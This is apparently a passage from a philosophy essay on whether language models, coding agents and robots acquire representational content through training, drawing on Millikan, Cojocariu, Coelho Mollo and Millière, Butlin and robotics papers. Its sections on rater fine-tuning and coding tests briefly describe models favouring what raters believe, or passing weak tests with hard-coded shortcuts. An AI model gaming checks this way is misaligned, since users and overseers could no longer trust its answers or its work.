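Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection for teleosemantics to apply. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, as traits that increase fitness do. One important difference they note is that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights in the direction of lower error. They don't think this matters for teleosemantics, because both processes supply a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

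They seem right about that difference. Suppose a geneticist deliberately gave some frogs a gene for sharper eyesight, and their descendants kept it because it helped them catch flies. The gene would surely have acquired a function even though its first appearance wasn't random, because a selected function depends on why the later items are there.

The timing of the change fits Millikan's account less well, because she requires that earlier items actually performed the function. When w is 0, the state has never affected a prediction, and gradient descent strengthens the connection because a stronger one *would have* helped. The first step is therefore more like the geneticist's intervention than like selection. After that, the state does affect predictions, and the connection persists partly because of this effect, since further training would weaken the connection if it made predictions worse.

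Training doesn't copy the connections in a language model. That is a problem if selection requires copies, but not on Garson's view that survival is enough. Shea's theory also allows functions to come from learning. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) use his theory to suggest that the lack of an evolutionary history needn't rule out representation in language models.

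Training retains weights, but the states that might represent something are temporary patterns of activity that the weights produce. A model reading a new sentence may enter a state it has never been in before. This needn't be a problem for teleosemantics, because the state could get its function from the mechanism that produces it, as a honeybee's dance does when it indicates a new meadow.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept what this implies for an untrained model whose random weights happened to match a trained model's exactly. It would give the same answers, but they say its states wouldn't be about anything, at least until further training gave them functions.

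### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Even if training can give a state a function, that function might only be to help predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call predicting the next piece of text a model's proximate function, and agree that the standard for it lies within language. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it performs by predicting text, and that some of these concern the world.

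Their most straightforward argument appeals to fine-tuning. In their example, engineers start with a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers and choose the one in each pair with more truth and less falsehood. The engineers then adjust the weights to make the chosen answers more probable and the rejected ones less probable, while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

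Suppose one answer gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the other gives Sydney, and the judges choose Canberra. If the model has a state that carries the information that Canberra is the capital, the adjustment should give this state more influence over what the model writes, though the model can still make mistakes. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states acquire the function of carrying information about the world, because training selected them for helping to produce true answers.

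They add that helpfulness and harmlessness, two other common aims of fine-tuning, also depend on the world. Advice about how to mend a tap is helpful only if it works. Williams draws a similar contrast between the two stages of training. In pre-training, the weights change according to how probable a word is after the words before it. Fine-tuning from human feedback tends to remove inappropriate answers because of what they mean.

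Grindrod objects that it would be odd if such a marginal procedure determined whether a system's states are about anything, since pre-training is responsible for most of what makes language models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive has little to do with having content. This is a good reply, since a frog's signal can have content even though the frog can't use language.

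But their view has a strange consequence. They imagine a model that has only had pre-training but, by an extraordinary coincidence, has the same weights as a fine-tuned one. They say that any states that fine-tuning grounds in the fine-tuned model would be ungrounded in the pre-trained one. The two models would give the same answers and respond in the same way to any change an engineer made, so the difference in content would reflect only why each model has its weights. Anyone who accepts Millikan's view of Swampman can accept this too, but it won't persuade anyone else.

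### When the raters are wrong

The people who compare a model's answers reward what they believe to be true. Cojocariu says that a language model's selection history "borrows its world-connection from human raters". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the more specific objection that after pre-training, a model's states represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs expressed in texts and ratings.

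Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and their beliefs match the facts in 950 cases. They reward an answer whenever they believe it. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs will lead to 1,000 rewards, while one that tracks the facts will lead to 950, because in the other 50 cases the raters reward the false answer instead of the true one.

This process appears to select for the state that tracks what raters believe. Only food feeds a frog, and a small, dark, moving speck is just a clue to food. Likewise, the raters' beliefs bring the reward, and the facts are just a clue to those beliefs. So if the frog's signal is about food rather than specks, as Millikan holds, the model's state is apparently about what people believe.

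Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that the facts explain most of the raters' beliefs. Raters believe that Canberra is Australia's capital because it is, so the fact is part of the reason for the reward. That is true, but given what the raters believe, the facts make no further difference to which answer they reward.

A better answer is that training can only favour states that a model can form. A state can track the raters' beliefs on new questions only if the model has some evidence of what they will believe. Suppose that 45 of their 50 mistakes are slips with no pattern and the other five come from a popular myth. The model could not predict the slips. Its best possible state would follow the myth on five questions and the facts on the rest, and would receive 955 rewards, only five more than a state that always tracked the facts. Careless raters are therefore less of a threat to this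 kind of grounding than raters who share a misconception.

Now suppose the raters check every answer against sources before judging it, which corrects 40 of their 50 mistakes and introduces no new ones. Their verdicts then match the facts in 990 cases and match what they believed before checking in 960.

| What the state tracks | Rewards if raters judge from memory | Rewards if raters check sources |
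|---|---|---|
| The raters' unaided beliefs | 1,000 | 960 |
| The verdicts they would reach after checking | 960 | 1,000 |
| The facts | 950 | 990 |

When raters check answers, their beliefs come to depend on the facts, so a state that tracks the facts does better than one that tracks what the raters would have said from memory. But a state that tracks the checked verdicts does better still. However careful the raters are, the reward depends on their verdict, so a critic can always say that the state represents the verdict. This reply matters less in practice as the verdicts become more accurate, but the philosophical point remains.

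One could argue that the function of a model's states depends partly on what its engineers wanted. Suppose a factory adjusts its thermometers to match a reference thermometer that reads one degree too high. Every thermometer it sells will agree with the reference, but we would still call them all inaccurate, because people make thermometers to measure temperature. Similarly, if engineers tell raters to choose the true answer, a reward for a false one is a fault in the process, and the model's states may still have the function of tracking the facts.

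This works for many functions, but it creates a problem for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want a model's states to be about the world independently of what people take them to mean. If the states' functions come from the engineers' intentions, those functions depend on other states that already have content. Such functions may be real, as a thermometer's is, but they don't help to explain how content could arise without an interpreter. The history of rewards is more helpful here, and it seems to favour belief.

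People's beliefs are also part of the world outside language. If a model's state represents what people believe about Australia, it is about people, not Australia. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* would then show that fine-tuned models represent the wrong part of the world for Coelho Mollo and Millière's purposes, not that they represent only text. What counts as an error would also change, because a model that repeated a popular myth would produce a false English sentence while its internal state correctly represented what people think.

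*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that a model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and ratings, and that because these people can easily distort those truths, nothing guarantees that the model represents the world. But a system's states can have content even if people could mislead it, just as an experimenter with a bag of pellets can deceive a frog as often as he likes. The 1,000 questions raise a different problem, because the raters' mistakes were part of the process that gave the state its function.

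Ratings may not record beliefs very well either. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that researchers who use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should check what ratings measure before improving how they use them. It warns that some raters may have no real preference to report. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) distinguishes the answers people give from the answers they prefer. Someone might prefer a long, confident answer to the short, hesitant one they would have written. If raters often do this, fine-tuning may favour states that track how confident an answer sounds. In their Brains Blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves suggest that models' states may have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts.

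### What a model gains by tracking more than text

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone can sometimes give a model's states functions that concern the world. The same situation can be described in a great many ways. A model could memorise a huge number of descriptions, or it could form states that track the situations described and use those states to predict the words. Tracking the situations takes fewer resources, so they think training will tend to favour it where it is possible.

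Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li and colleagues described in 2023. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. The researchers trained the model on lists of moves, such as "F5 D6 C3", without telling it the rules or describing the board. Othello has too many possible games for a model to memorise, but the model learned to give legal moves a high probability.

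Goldstein and Levinstein explain that the researchers then trained probes, which are separate programs that predict something from a model's internal activity. These probes predicted whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

This doesn't yet show that the model used a representation of the board, because a powerful probe might recover the list of moves from the model's activity, learn the rules in its own training and compute the position itself. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activity that the probes had identified so that it corresponded to a different position. The model's predictions changed to suit the new position, even when no legal game could reach it. In another study from 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that the model encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player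 whose turn it is. When they changed the encoding of a disc from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to match.

Othello-GPT therefore seems to meet Williams's requirement that a system exploit a correspondence, not merely have one. Lin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the model gets from positions to moves by thousands of separate rules rather than a few general principles. This complicates the conclusion but does not overturn it, because rules that start from positions still need something to supply the position.

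A position in Othello is less clearly part of the world beyond the text. A computer could produce lists of legal moves without anyone putting a disc on a board. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are a bit like a grammar, which allows some moves and excludes others. If the record is accurate, the position also follows from the moves, so a state of the model can't match the record and be wrong about the board. We therefore can't use the model's successes to tell whether its states are about the record or the board.

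Tracking the board would differ from tracking the record if the records contained mistakes. Suppose a player puts a disc on F5 and the scorer writes F4. The players' later moves would suit the real board, so a model that treated the record as correct would predict them badly. A model that could use those moves to detect the mistake would do better. With enough such mistakes, training a model to predict text would favour states that tracked the board and not just the record.

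Goldstein and Levinstein describe some experimental support for the general idea. Shai and colleagues (2024) trained models on sequences produced by processes whose hidden states determined only the probability of each symbol. The models' internal activity came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. It also carried information about symbols beyond the next one.

Later studies examined how larger models combine such states. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Ameisen and colleagues and Lindsey and colleagues (both 2025) traced the steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, produced particular answers. When writing rhyming verse, the model activated features for possible rhymes before writing the line that would end in one of them. It also combined separately stored facts to answer a question, and used many of the same features for a concept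 in English, French and Chinese. The shared features are hard to explain as statistics about the words of any one language, though they might reflect patterns in how people use words across languages.

According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the activity of larger models has more chances to correlate by accident with whatever a researcher is looking for. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity between different models' representations disappeared, although some local similarities remained. Evidence from interventions is therefore more valuable than a successful probe on its own.

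Ordinary writing differs from a game because what people write next usually depends on what they believe. A model continuing an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat will do badly if it always predicts the truth. So the problem about the raters' beliefs seems to arise in pre-training too. But *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that keeping track of truth is useful in many contexts, which could include predicting what people with different beliefs will write.

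Suppose ten groups of writers have views on the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each group is wrong about a different 50. A model could store a separate list of answers for each group, which would take 10,000 entries. It could instead store the true answers once and add each group's mistakes, which would take 1,000 + (10 × 50) = 1,500 entries. The second method includes a set of states that track the facts, even though the model only has to predict what people will say.

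But suppose that 20 of each group's mistakes are shared by all ten groups. The model could then store the consensus answers, including the 20 false ones, and add only 30 exceptions for each group. That would take 1,300 entries, fewer than it would need if it stored the true answers. Pre-training could therefore favour states that track the facts where writers make different mistakes, but not where they all make the same one.

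This makes the claim about pre-trained models in *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* look too general. Statistics about words determine the model's error, and therefore which weights survive. But a process that depends on one thing can select for states that track another. Whether a frog eats depends on where its tongue lands, and this has favoured states that track flies, not tongues. A teleosemanticist needs to know what explains a particular state's success, and in Othello the board position seems to be a large part of the explanation.

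The paper also argues that a system can be competent in ways that matter to the world, and can even understand, without having states directed at the world. If so, the dispute about content matters less to anyone who mainly wants to know what models can do. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* treats the whole model as something like a scientist's model and argues that it represents a class of suitable language that its makers have constructed, not the world directly. This could be true of the whole model even if some of its internal states tracked the board in a game.

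### Learning within a prompt

A language model can also often learn a new task from a few examples in a user's message, without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière's third argument is that this kind of learning can give the model's temporary states a function. They cite evidence that some models carry out a process like gradient descent while they read the examples. If the task concerns the world, they argue, this process selects patterns of activity that suit the world.

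In one of the experiments they have in mind, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, colour words paired with their red, green and blue values. After examples that were all shades of red, it could also place shades of blue. In a similar test, the model received grids of noughts containing a single 1 and had to give the 1's position. After examples with the 1 in the north and east, it could also answer correctly for the south and west.

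It isn't obvious that anything is selected in these experiments. The rat in Dretske's example pressed a lever and got food. The model, however, receives examples with their answers, and nothing rewards its own answers before the test. A temporary state might instead get its function from the mechanism that produces it, as an octopus's new skin pattern does. The state's content would then depend on what pre-training had selected that mechanism to do, so this argument fails if the argument from pre-training does.

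Patel and Pavlick also rotated the grids, so that the correct answers no longer matched the ordinary meanings of left and right. Impressively, the model could still learn from the examples. The result suggests that the examples in the prompt set the standard of correctness. An answer that would be right in everyday English could be wrong in the rotated task. Cojocariu says that learning within a prompt is even more clearly confined to language than the other kinds of training, and here he has a point. The model may be learning a relation between the examples, and that relation's connection to real directions may come from whoever wrote them.

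### Animals that people have bred

Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed standards would apply even if raters never made mistakes, because they would still decide what counted as success.

Selectively bred animals test his claim that an animal's own life sets the standard for its states. Hunters bred pointers from the dogs that were good at stopping to face a hidden bird. The dogs didn't have to eat the birds, so the standard came from what the hunters wanted. Even so, pointing seems to have the function of showing where a bird is, and a dog that points at an empty bush has made a mistake. A theory that denied this because the standard came from people would be hard to believe.

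A standard can even conflict with the animal's own good. Buyers liked the look of short muzzles, so breeders have given some bulldogs muzzles so short that the dogs struggle to breathe. The standard can also come from another animal rather than from people. A peacock's display succeeds if a peahen accepts him, so her preferences have shaped his tail.

Cojocariu could reply that a pointer still lives a life of its own. It smells the bird directly, and its wild ancestors hunted for themselves. Breeders only redirected abilities that already put dogs in contact with the world. They also chose which dogs would reproduce, so success still meant having offspring. All this is true, but by making this reply Cojocariu would give up the claim that a borrowed standard is what deprives a language model of content. The pointer's signals have content even though its standard is borrowed, so the important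 difference must be the dog's contact with birds or its stake in the result.

Training doesn't necessarily make use of a learner's direct contact with the world, so something like the problem of the raters' beliefs can also arise with dogs. Suppose a handler rewards a sniffer dog for barking at any suitcase that the handler thinks contains drugs. The dog may learn to watch the handler's face and bark when he seems to suspect a suitcase. Its bark would then be a sign of his suspicion, even though the dog could have smelled the drugs itself.

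A trainer can prevent this by hiding the drugs where the handler doesn't know about them and rewarding the dog only when it finds them. People still decide that the dog should look for drugs and not sausages, but its success now depends on what is in the suitcase. When raters rely on memory to judge a language model's answers, they choose the standard and also decide whether the model has met it, and that second role lets their mistakes into the selection history.

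## Systems trained by the results of their own actions

When people rate a chatbot's answers, the model's reward depends on what those people believe about the facts. Engineers can avoid this by basing the reward on the result of the model's action. For example, a model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model gets a reward only if the program works.

Systems trained by the results of their own actions test Cojocariu's scope condition, which requires selection to happen in the medium that a system's states carry information about. Cojocariu objects that raters apply standards like factual accuracy only "as linguistic judgments about linguistic outputs". But a program that crashes or a robot that drops a cup has failed regardless of any such judgment. If these systems still lack grounding, the medium of selection can't be the whole reason, and the most likely remaining explanations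 are a lack of stakes and a lack of felt experience.

### Programs, proofs and computer tasks

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands. Engineers usually pre-train it on text that includes a lot of code, then often train it on recorded solutions so that it learns to produce the steps a person or another model took. After that, it makes its own attempts. For example, engineers might give it a faulty program and let it try several repairs. Another program tests each repair, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more probable. The agent already has examples of successful work from the recorded solutions, and its own attempts provide information about which of its actions lead to working programs.

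Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years, and the tests try 2023, 2024 and 2025. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four will pass, although 1900 is divisible by four and wasn't a leap year. A function that returns true only for 2024 will pass too. These tests therefore reward a state that tracks the calendar's real rule no more than one that tracks a shortcut. Adding 1900 and 2000 to the tests would rule out both shortcuts, but the reward would still depend on the tests and not on the calendar.

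This gap is narrowest in mathematics. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Unless the checker is faulty, a formal proof that passes is valid, so a state that tracks the verdict also tracks validity. (The formal statement may still differ from the theorem a mathematician had in mind.) The gap can be much wider for computer tasks. Engineers might train an agent to book flights on a copy of an airline's website and reward it when the right booking appears in the database. The agent would then have a long record of successful bookings, but none would have reserved a seat on a real flight.

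The scope condition therefore seems to apply to particular states rather than whole systems. Suppose a coding agent repairs a payroll program. It learned by working with files, commands and error messages, so its states about these things developed through direct contact with them. They can also pass a test like the one Cojocariu sets for the frog's signal, because the error message disappears when the fault does. But nobody's pay affected the agent's training, so any states it has about salaries still depend on what people have written.

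Cojocariu could reply that files and error messages are text too. They are, but the reward didn't depend on whether the code resembled what people write. The agent can also act on a program, and what the program does when it runs doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it.

### Robots that copy and robots that practise

Giving a model a camera or a body doesn't guarantee that it learns from the results of its actions. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that training CLIP to match images with captions selected for anything beyond that matching. In SayCan, a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a separate robot controller. They think the robot's body adds nothing to what the language model represents, because nobody trained the language model on the robot's successes and failures.

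Newer robots use vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, to turn images and instructions into movements. Their training data include images, language, the positions of the robot's own parts, recorded movements and task descriptions. In their Brains Blog summary of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that training retains some of the models' internal states because those states help the robot choose actions that bring about the right result.

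However, robots often learn from demonstrations. A person steers a robot by remote control while it folds a shirt, and a model learns to produce the movements the person chose. A model trained only in this way keeps the states that help predict what a demonstrator did next, much as a language model keeps the states that help predict what a writer wrote next. The shirt affects the training because the demonstrator was responding to it. But if the model predicts a different movement that would have folded the shirt just as well, the training still counts that movement as an error.

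Copying also has the practical drawback that a small mistake can put the robot in a position that no demonstrator recorded. If the chance of this is one per cent each second, the robot has about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding it for 100 seconds.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) describes how Physical Intelligence trained a robot model through practice as well as copying. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. It then attempted particular tasks, such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and experts sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake.

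A single label for a long attempt doesn't show which movements helped. A second network, the value function, therefore learns to estimate how much longer the task will take. Suppose it estimates that a shirt needs another 60 seconds of work, and ten seconds later it estimates 40. The robot has made 20 seconds' progress in ten, so its movements were ten seconds better than expected. If the robot had crumpled the shirt and the estimate had risen to 75 seconds, its movements would have been 10 + 75 − 60 = 25 seconds worse than expected.

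The training program marks movements as positive if they beat a threshold and negative if they don't. The policy, the network that chooses the robot's movements, then learns from both kinds, along with their marks. Afterwards the engineers can prompt it to produce positive movements. As Physical Intelligence explains on its website, a robot that only copied its own past behaviour would learn to keep making the same mistakes.

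Amin and colleagues report that, on some of the hardest tasks, this method more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed the task and roughly halved its failures. The system made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence described another method for short, precise movements that are hard to learn from demonstrations alone, such as aligning a screwdriver with a tiny screw.

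People still play a part in this training. The company says on its website that the robot "judges for itself" which of its behaviours were better, but the paper describes the rewards as human feedback. Both descriptions are partly right, because the value function rates individual movements but was trained on data that people had labelled. If those people saw the shirts only from above, training could favour shirts that only looked folded from that angle. Even so, the robot's movements affect the rating by changing the shirt, whereas someone can rate a chatbot's claim about Canberra without looking at Canberra.

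### Functions and goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that a system trained by reinforcement learning can have goals, while one trained by supervised learning has only functions. His example of supervised learning is AlexNet, a program that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. After each guess during training, it received the correct label, and an algorithm adjusted its weights.

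AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for being an agent. A certain pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and the pattern came to produce the answer "panda" partly because of that correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin compares it to a heart, which has a function but isn't an agent.

His main example of reinforcement learning is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and nothing told it what the best move would have been. Each move also changed what it saw next, so it had to learn that some moves pay off only later. DQN keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

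R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that seems best there, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a player fetches a key, which earns nothing, and then opens a door, which earns 1 and ends the game. Let γ be 0.9, and let the value estimates for both actions start at 0 and move by half their error. In the first game, the estimate for fetching the key stays at 0 and the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5. In the second game, the error for fetching the key is 0 + (0.9 × 0.5) − 0 = 0.45. Its estimate rises to 0.225 only because fetching the key makes it possible to open the door.

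For Butlin, a system is an agent if it learns to produce outputs because of how they contribute to later success. A language model that has only been pre-trained isn't an agent, because its predictions during training don't affect the text it sees next. A program trained by supervised learning to imitate DQN wouldn't be one either, even if it made the same moves. But DQN itself would still be an agent after engineers stopped its learning, because its moves would still result from the right kind of learning.

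By this standard, a coding agent trained on its own attempts has goals, but a robot trained only on demonstrations doesn't. A chatbot tuned by raters may have goals too, because each word it writes becomes part of its next input and the raters judge the whole answer. π∗0.6 also seems to qualify, though less obviously. Its policy learns by imitating recorded movements, but the labels on those movements depend on their results.

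After each round of practice, π∗0.6's engineers train a new policy, starting again from the pre-trained model and using the records of earlier attempts. The connections that produced a good fold in one round therefore needn't survive into the next, but the new policy still reproduces the movement, partly because similar movements helped before. This process fits Millikan's idea of copying better than the gradual adjustment of a single network does.

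Butlin says his paper isn't about representation, and his distinction doesn't settle which systems have content. AlexNet's panda pattern could have the function of indicating pandas even though AlexNet has no goals. But if he is right, a whole system can be subject to a standard of success without being alive.

### Comparing the systems

Selection can also act on robots and programs more directly. Engineers can try out many robot controllers, copy the best ones with small random changes and discard the rest. They can also write programs that copy themselves within a computer's memory, where new copies overwrite old ones.

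The table asks three questions about each kind of system, based on the three factors that Cojocariu says coincide in animals.

| System | Does selection happen in the world represented? | Where does the standard of success come from? | Does the system have stakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained text model | Only if its states are about text | The next piece of text | No |
| Chatbot tuned by raters | Only through the raters' judgements | The raters | No |
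| Coding agent | Yes for programs, but not for whatever the programs are about | Tests that its makers chose | No |
| Robot trained on demonstrations | Partly, through other people's handling of real objects | The demonstrators' movements | No |
| Robot trained on its own attempts | Yes | People's labels for the results | Not in its training |
| Robot evolved for a task | Yes, unless the trials are simulated | A score that engineers chose | Only in that a poor controller isn't copied |
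| Self-copying program | Yes, if its states are about the computer's memory | Whether it gets copied | Its own persistence |

The self-copying program is most like the frog, because selection happens in the memory where the program acts, and success means that the program or its copies persist. But it would be odd to say that such a program could have grounded states and a robot that folds shirts couldn't. Someone who thinks a system must have something at stake presumably means more than that it could be overwritten.

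### Whether content needs stakes

On organisational accounts such as Barandiaran and Rama's, norms come from the way an organism keeps producing its own parts. A program in a computer's memory doesn't do this. It stays as it is until something overwrites it, so on this view, being preserved by selection doesn't give it norms of its own.

For Barandiaran and Rama, a habit also maintains itself by producing the behavior that strengthens it. A robot whose weights no longer change lacks this feature, because folding a shirt leaves its policy unchanged. π∗0.6's attempts affect later policies, but only because engineers collect the records and retrain the model.

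They also set three requirements for goal-directed behaviour. The system must start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action if something disturbs it, and stop in a way that reflects whether it has reached the goal. The robot seems to meet at least the second requirement. In one episode that Amin and colleagues show, an arm crumples a folded shirt, and the robot recovers and folds it. So a robot may show some signs of goal-directed behaviour without the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and Rama take to be the source of its norms.

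To see whether self-maintenance matters for content, suppose two robots have had the same training in picking up cups. One runs on mains power. The other has to find its own charger, and if its battery runs flat, a program erases its controller. Someone knocks both robots' cameras, and each robot reaches three centimetres to the left of its cup. Both miss because a state retained for guiding the arm to cups no longer matches the cup's position. The second robot arguably has more to lose, but that doesn't help explain why it missed.

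Training can provide a standard for representing the cup's position correctly, whether or not the robot has anything to lose. If content requires only such a standard, it doesn't require stakes. Someone who thinks content does require stakes could say that the first robot's miss is a failure only for people who want the cup, while a miss might bring the second robot closer to being erased. This difference is a good reason to distinguish what is bad for a system from what it represents incorrectly.

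Rats provide a similar case, since they will press a lever for electrical brain stimulation that neither feeds them nor helps them breed. If Dretske's rat got this stimulation instead of food, its brain state would presumably still acquire the function of indicating the light. A critic can answer that the rat's capacity to learn from rewards evolved in animals that needed food. But those stakes belonged to the rat's ancestors, and the critic would have to explain why they count if an engineer's stakes don't.

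Having something at stake wouldn't be enough for enactivists such as Hutto and Myin either, since they deny content even to frogs. But an emphasis on action doesn't by itself rule out representation. *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* (Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues, 2021) argues that reinforcement learning lets us state action-oriented views of the mind in terms of representations, because the learner chooses actions using a model that predicts what will happen. This argument fits some systems better than others, since DQN, for example, learned to play without such a model.

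Cojocariu would probably reject even a robot that learns from its own attempts, because training on large batches of data isn't a series of encounters that matter to the learner. π∗0.6 folds shirts one at a time, but its training pools the records of many attempts, and nothing suggests that the shirts matter to it. This may be a good reason to deny that the robot experiences anything, but the scope condition as he states it requires much less, and the robot seems to meet it for shirts.

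### What bears the content

Many of these systems have several parts. A coding agent, for example, may combine a language model with a file of notes, a search tool and a program that runs commands. In their Brains Blog summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts of such a system might acquire content through different histories.

Suppose an agent writes in its notes that the code for reading dates is in a file called "utils". A programmer then moves the code, and the next day the agent reads the note, opens the file and doesn't find the code there. As an English sentence, the note is false whether or not any machine reads it. It may also have a function that comes from training. If engineers rewarded the agent for finishing tasks that took several sessions, it may have learned to write notes because later sessions could use them. The session that writes a note is then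 its producer, and the session that reads it is its consumer. If the engineers added the notes file only after training, the notes have no such history, just as SayCan's language model has no history of learning from its robot body.

The two possible sources of content would be easier to separate if training led the agent to write notes that no English speaker could understand. An agent might write "q7" whenever the function was in a particular file, because tasks had gone well when one session wrote "q7" and the next opened that file. The content of "q7" would come from the rewards, as it does for the signals in a signalling game, and couldn't come from English.

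In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced long-term and short-term memory for its robot models, which lets them carry out tasks lasting more than ten minutes. A robot that cooks might store a record that it has already added salt. On a theory like Millikan's, the record itself could represent this fact, and its content would depend partly on how the policy uses it. Butlin, by contrast, attributes goals to whole systems, because the whole system interacts with its surroundings. The record could therefore have content and the robot could have the goal of making soup, even if no single part had both.

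It is harder to say what would have something at stake. Many robots can run the same policy, and if a kitchen fire destroys one, the others still have identical weights. Anyone who thinks that content requires stakes has to decide whether the thing with something to lose is the robot's body, its own copy of the policy or the weights all the robots share.
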